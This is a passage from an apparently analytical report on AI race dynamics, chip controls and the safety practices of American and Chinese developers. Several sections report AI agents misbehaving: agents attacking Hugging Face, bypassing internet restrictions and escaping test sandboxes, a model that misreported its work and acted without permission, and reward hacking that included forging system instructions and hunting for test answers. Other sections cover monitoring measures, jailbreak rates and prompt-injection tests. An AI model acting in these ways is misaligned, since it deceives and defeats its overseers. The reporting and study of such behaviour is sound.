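Jensen and colleagues study what happens when two developers pay different prices for compute. In one example, they hold one developer's price fixed and gradually lower the other's. Unless theta is low, the chance of a safe outcome first falls, because the cheaper compute intensifies the race. As the price approaches zero, a safe outcome becomes almost certain. The favoured developer is then so far ahead that its rival can hardly compete, and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. Conversely, raising one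 developer's price over the first part of this range improves overall safety, so a chip control could help even without producing an overwhelming lead. With a low theta, the same price rise would make the outcome less safe.

In this model, an overwhelming advantage is safe partly because the prize has a fixed size. If a better AI is worth more in itself, the winner has a reason to keep spending on performance after its rivals have dropped out. American companies earn more by selling stronger models, so they are unlikely to stop spending on performance once China no longer threatens their lead.

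The paper also compares helping a developer that gets more performance out of each unit of compute with helping its less productive rival. The answer depends on whose AI can cause a disaster:

- If every developer's AI can cause one and theta is low, helping the more productive developer is worse. The wider gap in capability pushes the weaker developer to cut corners.
- If every developer's AI can cause one and theta is high enough, helping the more productive developer is better. It can then relax and spend more on safety, while the weaker one would have skimped anyway. At the highest values of theta, helping neither is better still.
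- If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better for almost any plausible theta.

The low-theta case is the purest form of catch-up pressure, because a widening gap makes the laggard careless. It appears only when the laggard's AI is itself dangerous. It is also unclear which country's developers are more productive in this sense. American companies have far more chips, but Chinese ones have done some of the best work on getting more out of each chip. If China's developers are more productive, controls favour the less productive side, and the advice in the second and third cases counts against controls.

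Helping the more careful side isn't always right either. Jensen and colleagues model two developers who disagree about how difficult safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, cheap compute should go to the developer that thinks safety is hard. If the disagreement is small, helping the more careful developer often makes the outcome worse. Something similar happens when one developer thinks it would lose more from a disaster. Giving the careful developer cheap compute makes the reckless one cut corners to keep up. If the reckless one gets the cheap compute instead, its advantage reduces the pressure to cut corners.

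This weakens a common argument for the American lead, that it is better for the more responsible side to be ahead. In this model, the argument holds only if the two sides' attitudes differ widely and the loser's AI does no harm. The findings come from solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so they held in every case tested but are not proven. The model also has each developer make its choices once, with no chance to respond as the race goes on.

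### When the leader can pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which appeared shortly after Amodei's call for pacing, focuses on timing. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm's AI is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk increases the further above it the AI is. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

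The paper examines two kinds of behaviour. In the first, both firms race all the time. In the second, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader may run up to some distance above the threshold and then pause until safety or the rival catches up. Once the firms are level and close enough to the threshold, both move at the pace of safety. Which behaviour can last depends on the risk of racing compared with the profit from it:

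- If the risk is low, the firms race. Two level firms that advance together earn more by racing than they lose through danger, so neither will keep to a safe pace for good.
- If the risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. What a firm does depends on what it expects from its rival.
- If the risk is high, the firms can pace but constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Slowing down briefly pays even against a rival that never does.

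In one of the paper's numerical examples, which falls in the intermediate range, a firm with a small lead is exactly at the safety threshold. If its rival will slow down after catching up, the leader does best to slow down now. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by keeping to the pace of safety until the rival catches up and then racing. It gets 0.3448, about 1.5% more, by racing from the start, so it doesn't slow down. Both firms would prefer the safe path, but the leader can't reach it by slowing down alone.

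Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, when the leader slows to the pace of safety work, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The United States can't follow this strategy if it insists on a permanent lead. Amodei's plan to use up only part of the lead is safer for the United States, but under it China wouldn't catch up and gain its own reason to slow down.

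Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that can conceal its newest model for a time can accelerate in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The paper concludes that openness about internal models makes pacing easier to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect because the teams in their model choose once and never see what the other side has done. In a race with time to respond, each side can answer a breach if it knows what its rival is doing.

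*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so it lowers the payoffs from moving first and moving second by the same amount. The loss cancels out when a player compares the two, so even an enormous danger doesn't make either player wait. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down does reduce the danger, since the risk depends on the most advanced AI in existence. This disagreement matters for China policy because warnings about shared catastrophe can only influence a Chinese developer that thinks its own restraint would reduce the danger.

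### Laggards that give up

In some models, a follower may give up or spend less instead of continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh cite studies of research races from the 1980s, by Fudenberg and others and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in which a firm that is behind can become discouraged because it has to pay for its research whether or not it wins. Suppose finishing first is worth 100, the race will cost another 20 and only the winner earns anything. A firm with a 30% chance of winning can expect to earn 30 on average, so it stays in. If it falls further behind and its chance drops to 10%, it can expect to earn only 10 and does better to give up or spend less.

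The follower in the 2026 model keeps racing instead of becoming discouraged, because development has no direct cost and a more capable AI earns more money even in second place. Chinese developers partly fit these assumptions. Their research is expensive, and the start-ups have little capital to lose. But second place does pay, because a model a few months behind the frontier can still win users, and fast following makes it cheaper to stay that close. The large internet groups can fund AI from their other businesses, so they are probably closer to the follower that never stops. A start-up could realistically be discouraged from continuing.

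A laggard determined to catch up may hurry more as the lead grows. A discouraged one stops chasing the frontier and no longer has a competitive reason to skip a month of testing, although it may also have less money for the tests. A moderate lead could then be worse for Chinese safety work than either a very short or a very long one. ByteDance stopped distilling even though its founder still wanted to pass the leaders, which shows that a laggard that has money and isn't discouraged doesn't always take the fastest route. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards hurry, although its findings on race position came from exploratory analysis.

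### Danger from the runner-up's own model

In the lead-and-enmity model, the runner-up's safety could fall to zero without harming anyone, because only the winner's AI ever exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an AI behind the frontier also adds no danger. Both models leave out the fourth premise of the pressure argument, that Chinese safety work matters to the rest of the world. Weak safeguards on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can do harm whether or not its maker wins the race.

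*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, both with dangerous AI, up to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's, and its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The paper's percentages come from a pessimistic scenario in which one country developing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, so only the comparisons between them are informative.

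In one model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and 13 points of this come from the follower. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, the chance falls to 29%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. If the follower carries on to the end with its own dangerous AI, the follower's safety work matters more than how long the leader pauses. In that case, the leader's pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%. With the pause, the risk would fall to 62% if the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, or to 47% if the follower instead adopted half of the leader's progress on safety.

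Gan also tests ways of lengthening the lead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the time the follower needs to catch a paused leader from 12 months to 13.3. The chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24% if the leader uses the extra time, but by only about one percentage point if it still pauses for 12 months. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's research lowers the risk to 18%, again mostly because the leader can pause for longer.

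These results favour controls, but Gan assumes that shortage, haste and distrust don't reduce the follower's safety work. The calculation therefore includes the benefit of a longer lead but leaves out the harm described in the pressure argument. The model also makes the follower's safety research depend on the share of its compute devoted to safety, not the amount, so a country with a tenth of the chips would learn as much about safety if it kept the same share. That may be reasonable for ideas that researchers work out on paper, but much alignment research needs chips.

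### Safety's share and total risk

Total risk may fall even if a chip shortage makes Chinese companies use a smaller share of their compute for safety, because companies with fewer chips build weaker models more slowly. A policy can move the share of compute used for safety, the amount used for safety and the chance of a disaster in different directions.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that a constant share of a growing stock of compute grows too. When compute doubles every six months, a 5% share provides twice as much compute for safety research after half a year. A company could therefore let the share for safety decline for years while running more safety experiments every month. During a chip shortage, a company can keep the share constant and still run fewer experiments.

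The speed of development may also matter more than the share of compute devoted to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race among three companies under different rules, using the same pessimistic scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when the companies devote 5% of their compute to safety, and 53.6% when each must devote 25%. If they keep the safety share at 5% but agree to develop much more slowly, the chance is 4.1%. The slower path takes 69 months instead of 18, which leaves far more time for safety knowledge to accumulate. On this view, a chip control could do more good by slowing China down than harm by displacing safety work, particularly if the United States slows down too.

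*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings very powerful AI sooner, but the risk of disaster once it arrives can rise or fall, depending on the size of the market. Taking resources away would therefore always delay very powerful AI, but would not always make it safer.

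The formula that Jensen and colleagues use can show whether a chip control reduces risk. Suppose a Chinese company uses 10 of its 100 units of compute for safety and 90 for performance, and a chip control leaves it with 40 units, of which it uses 2 for safety and 38 for performance. Safety compute has fallen by 80%, and its share of the total has halved. With alpha and beta at 0.5 and a theta of 1, the odds of a safe outcome fall by 31%. With a theta of 2, which means a stronger link between performance and danger, they rise by 6% because the weaker model is easier to make safe. The break-even theta is about 1.9, compared with 1 if the company keeps its original split. The more the company cuts safety's share, the stronger the link between performance and danger has to be for the control to reduce risk.

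Fast following changes this calculation because a company can recover performance by distilling a stronger model without doing any more safety work. Suppose the same company spends 2 units on safety, and copying lets it perform as if it still spent 75 on performance. The odds of a safe outcome then fall by 46%, even with a theta of 2. A chip shortage is therefore most likely to increase the danger from Chinese models when Chinese developers can make up for it by copying.

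## How people and American companies behave when they fear falling behind

Depending on their assumptions, the formal models predict that a developer falling behind will cut its precautions, keep them or drop out of the race. Direct evidence is scarce because researchers cannot randomly assign real AI companies to lead or trail. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of paid volunteers played companies racing to develop a technology. American AI companies provide a second kind of evidence, because they compete openly and publish safety policies whose successive versions outsiders can compare.

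### A race between volunteers

The volunteers came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe move advanced a player one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid better in the round itself. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player in front then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

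Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round:

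| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. With the higher maximums, a player does better by matching the rival's choice. Someone who copies the rival in this game may therefore be playing well, without any special fear of losing.

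### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people and, after dropouts, failed comprehension tests and missing data, analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Before collecting data, they publicly registered two predictions, that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at the 90% maximum and 55.8% at the 60% maximum.

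Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than those in the 60% group. But the researchers added the 10% group later, after the first players did not behave as the original model predicted. South Africans also made up 67 of the 97 players in the 10% group and 24 of the 105 in the 60% group, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the players.

The paper takes its title from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after collecting the data and are more likely to find accidental ones. The strongest pattern was imitation. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who had just played Safe and held an average position in the race had about 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe after the rival played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. A pattern this strong would rarely appear by accident if rivals had no influence (coefficient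 0.607, p = 0.002).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant when the analysis controlled for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). But after a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, leaders were slightly more likely than laggards to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis, which assumes that a lead matters equally in all situations, also found slightly more Unsafe play among leaders, though that result was not significant either.

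The evidence for imitation is also weaker under the researchers' preregistered statistical method, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. The rival's estimated influence falls by more than half, and its p-value rises to 0.057. Some apparent replies to the rival's last move may come from pairs that settled early into one way of playing.

### From volunteers to companies

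The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. Showing that would require a comparison group playing alone for similar rewards. The results do suggest that people respond more to what a rival does than to the size of the danger, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed almost nothing.

The game is a poor copy of the AI industry in several ways. The setback hurts only the winner, so a trailing player can choose Unsafe at no risk unless it catches up, whereas an open-weight model with weak safeguards can harm other people even if it is months behind the best. A trailing player also gains half a step in each round that it plays Unsafe and its rival plays Safe, but a start-up with a tenth of its rival's chips may skip every safety test and still be behind. Finally, the players saw each other's choices after every round, while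 companies seldom know how long a rival tested its model. This last difference matters a good deal if imitation is the main mechanism, because a company can only imitate what it believes its rivals are doing.

The volunteers were playing for a bonus of at most £5, and nobody was there to object to their choices. A company has engineers who can complain or resign and customers who may leave after an accident, but also investors who want growth. The game can't show which of these pressures is strongest.

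Many experts still find the danger plausible. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts ranked competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as before. The survey measures belief, and Han is one of its many co-authors, so it adds little independent support to the experiment.

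### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparations for severe risks, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Shorter reviews alone don't show whether automation sped up the same tests or the company ran fewer of them.

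The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections they require. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and determine that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. A single competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards, though the company promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

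Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version no longer makes that promise unconditionally. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, Anthropic describes the difficulty of pausing alone as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

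Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern models able to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
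- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so. The policy closely resembles a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han used to explain their players' behaviour, in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival. It also follows the reasoning behind a long American lead, since a company that is clearly ahead promises more caution than one that is level with its rivals.

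Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but credited it with admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking them later. The credit is fair, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false comfort, although a firm promise might also have made rivals more willing to match it.

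Companies have loosened their policies without citing competition from rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying that the relevant threats did not depend on such insiders stealing a model. Both explanations are reasonable, and the changes also saved effort.

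*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's policy, before the rewrite, scored highest at 34%. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and several companies measured their risk relative to their competitors'. If each company only promises to add little danger to what others have already created, the whole industry can lower its standards without any company breaking its word. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy requires.

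### The models OpenAI held back

OpenAI paused some of its model training in the summer of 2026, which is evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety concerns. Hundreds of its internal agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Separately, on 7 August the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for the models OpenAI planned to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August.

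Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any part of development over safety. OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pause at the Critical level, and it did so even though Anthropic had withdrawn a similar commitment six months earlier. OpenAI says the stricter security "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

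OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's own tests of Astra, the model it then prepared for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with decoy targets, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack systems outside its task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment research, so the delay can't explain all of the improvement.

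On 28 September OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the company gave up a gain in capability by cancelling it. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* points out that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, whom OpenAI and Anthropic compete to win as customers. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

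This is the best recent example of a company choosing safety over speed in a close race, but several things made the choice easier. OpenAI still had an earlier Astra model to sell, so it gave up an upgrade but not its place near the frontier. A model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company had commercial as well as safety reasons for its choice. It was also under scrutiny after the Australian government and the United Nations found that its agents had got into their websites.

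Rivals had also eased the pressure. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A company loses less by slowing down if it expects its competitors to do the same. This fits the imitation that Fernández Domingos and Han observed, in this case toward caution, though public statements are much weaker evidence of what rivals will do than the moves their players could see.

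Restraint has also spread without a binding agreement. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most capable hacking systems to vetted users. When every leading company holds back the same kind of product, none loses customers to the others by doing so.

### Chinese rivals and American ones

None of these decisions has a clear connection to China. In its account of GPT-6.1 Astra, Mint names Anthropic as the competitor. The relevant passages in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework refer to competitors in general and don't mention a country.

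Anthropic's conditions for delaying a model also depend on its American rivals. Its promise to delay applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and its competitors include OpenAI and Google. A longer American lead over China would therefore not trigger the promise by itself. For chip controls to make Anthropic more cautious under its own rules, the other American companies would also have to fall behind or contain the risk themselves.

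China may still matter in two indirect ways. The first is through federal policy. Firstpost reports that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it said policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth while discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level. Fear of China, which Sacks expressed when he said that every month counts, is one reason for that shift, though Anthropic did not say so. The second is through the wording of OpenAI's clause, which covers any frontier developer. If a Chinese company released a dangerous open-weight model without safeguards, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its own requirements. In that case, a policy that led Chinese developers to cut safety work would weaken American safety work as well.

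The American record is most informative about companies that are nearly level, and less so about one that is six months behind and short of chips. It supports the claim that developers adjust their caution to what they expect their rivals to do, which may well be true in China, where several companies are also close competitors. The American record does not directly test whether a wider gap makes the trailing company more careless.

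### Effort in total, in share and in speed

"Cutting safety work" can mean spending less on it, giving it a smaller share of resources or finishing it sooner. The clearest evidence concerns speed, and it is mixed. OpenAI reportedly shortened its reviews by 2025, then delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

Total safety effort at OpenAI and Anthropic probably grew. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at or above Sol's level use tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which can alert staff. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it added regular public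 reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of the reports.

It is much harder to say whether safety's share of resources rose or fell. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If that activity took up a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would add only 5% to the total, and compute for developing new models may have grown faster than that. Neither company's policy commits it to a minimum share for safety.

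Safety work can also come too late even when the total is growing. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which models used tools. It extended the coverage only after the attack. In September, with the stricter controls in place, another agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models.

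## What safety work Chinese developers do today

Outsiders know much less about Chinese developers' safety work than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Chinese developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, look for weaknesses in them and study why their agents cheat. They publish almost no tests for the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and escape from human control. If they aren't running such tests privately either, they have little of this work to cut, and American pressure could do harm mainly by preventing work they would otherwise have started.

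### How much they publish

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

In a later and larger count, the American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of those specific models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count a company's general statement that it had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

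The 3.6% figure makes the record look worse than it is in one respect. *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report from عرب 48, explains that SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model as a separate release and did not extend the main model's results to the others. Alibaba, which releases dozens of variants, would therefore score badly even if it thoroughly tested each flagship. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the companies by their percentages. The figure also overstates testing for catastrophic risk, because it includes tests for toxic language or privacy, which reveal little about that risk.

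SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. It gave no comparable figures for American developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication (copying themselves to other computers) without publishing the results, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In *The problem with DeepSeek*, Transformer could not establish whether the company had tested its V3.2 model before release, though it thought the model was probably too weak to be dangerous. Private tests can still stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company is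 doing more or fewer of them, so they cannot judge whether US pressure is leading it to cut this work.

### What the companies do

Leading American developers publish frontier safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found no such policy at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. An earlier blog post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, made the same claim about all the leading Chinese companies.

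DeepSeek describes its safety work mostly in general terms. It says it attacks its own models throughout development to find their weaknesses and uses safety data in training, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. It also advises people who use its models as agents to restrict the agents' permissions and require human approval for important actions. Its technical papers are more candid. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points out that one of them reports jailbreaks working on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but Lingua Sinica's researchers still found DeepSeek's website easy to jailbreak.

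The companies have published most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. OpenAI identified this as a main reason its agents attacked Hugging Face. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews what Chinese developers admitted about it in their 2026 technical papers. Zhipu, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi all reported agents that searched outside websites for test answers. After DeepSeek blocked its model from the code-sharing site GitHub, the model reached it another way. It also tried to forge system instructions and brought down some of the company's internal systems. Moonshot reported that an early Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. MiniMax discussed how its models cheated on mathematical proofs, but not whether its agents tried to leave the sandbox, the closed environment where developers test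 them.

In June, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking can't be patched like an ordinary bug, because it is an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. In September, another Alibaba group compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The group did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

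This is real alignment research, and it would be a loss if the companies cut it. They also have a commercial reason to do it, since customers won't pay for an agent that fakes its results. They have much less commercial reason to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and that kind of testing is missing from the public record.

Moonshot is the clearest example of a Chinese company giving up some capability for safety. In October 2026 it removed hacking-related material from the data and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without the restrictions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights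 that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise probably restricts Moonshot little for now because American models are still ahead, and it would allow the company to release a model as good at hacking as the best American one. Moonshot also reviewed its safeguards after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

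Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to a September 2026 briefing listed in *AI Safety in China* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Zhipu also published a list of software vulnerabilities the model had found, which the company said were already public, and then took the list down. It now says state databases will publish future findings. Colville sees this as a sign that Chinese companies' disclosures depend on the government even when the companies want to be open.

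There is little evidence about safety staff. The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba divides safety work between its Qwen team and a company-wide security team. ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by a former TikTok executive, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a data team, and its reported duties include finding, cleaning and generating training data and checking its quality, so it may do very little of the safety work that matters here. Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations, but that is not the same as a plan for responding when a model reaches a dangerous capability.

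### Tests by outsiders

Outside tests show how well a company's safeguards work, regardless of what it publishes about them. In 2025 CAISI gave DeepSeek's R1-0528 model overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. The model complied with 94% of them, while American reference models complied with 8%, according to Anthropic's *2028*.

CAISI's next detailed results are more mixed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the weights of Zhipu's model and ran them on its own servers. It then tested the safeguards in several ways:

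- **Malicious requests about hacking.** CAISI sent 30 requests with a clearly harmful purpose, first in plain form and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times.
- **Hacking as an agent.** CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It could take up to 300 turns on each, and it never refused.
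- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but far more than the American ones.
- **Hijacking.** CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working as an agent. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system refined for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

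GLM-5.2 seems better at recognising requests that sound criminal than dangerous work described neutrally. This weakness is in hacking, the area where the model is strongest. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

CAISI's comparison puts Zhipu at a disadvantage because it tested American models as the public gets them, with filters that check requests and answers, while it tested GLM-5.2 with only the refusals trained into the model. Zhipu's own service might block more. But people who download the weights don't get any filters from that service, so CAISI's comparison is the relevant one for them.

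Other recent tests also found weak safeguards. According to AI Under Heaven, the UK's AI Security Institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's restrictions on hacking help simply by asking again. In *Security Stress Test*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI called DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards brittle. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox that the UK institute was using to test it, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

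Chinese companies differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. In tests from late 2025 by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, MiniMax M2 resisted every jailbreak, as did a Claude model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42% and one Qwen model only 32%, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. MiniMax and Moonshot are both start-ups, so a shortage of money and chips can't by itself explain the gap between them.

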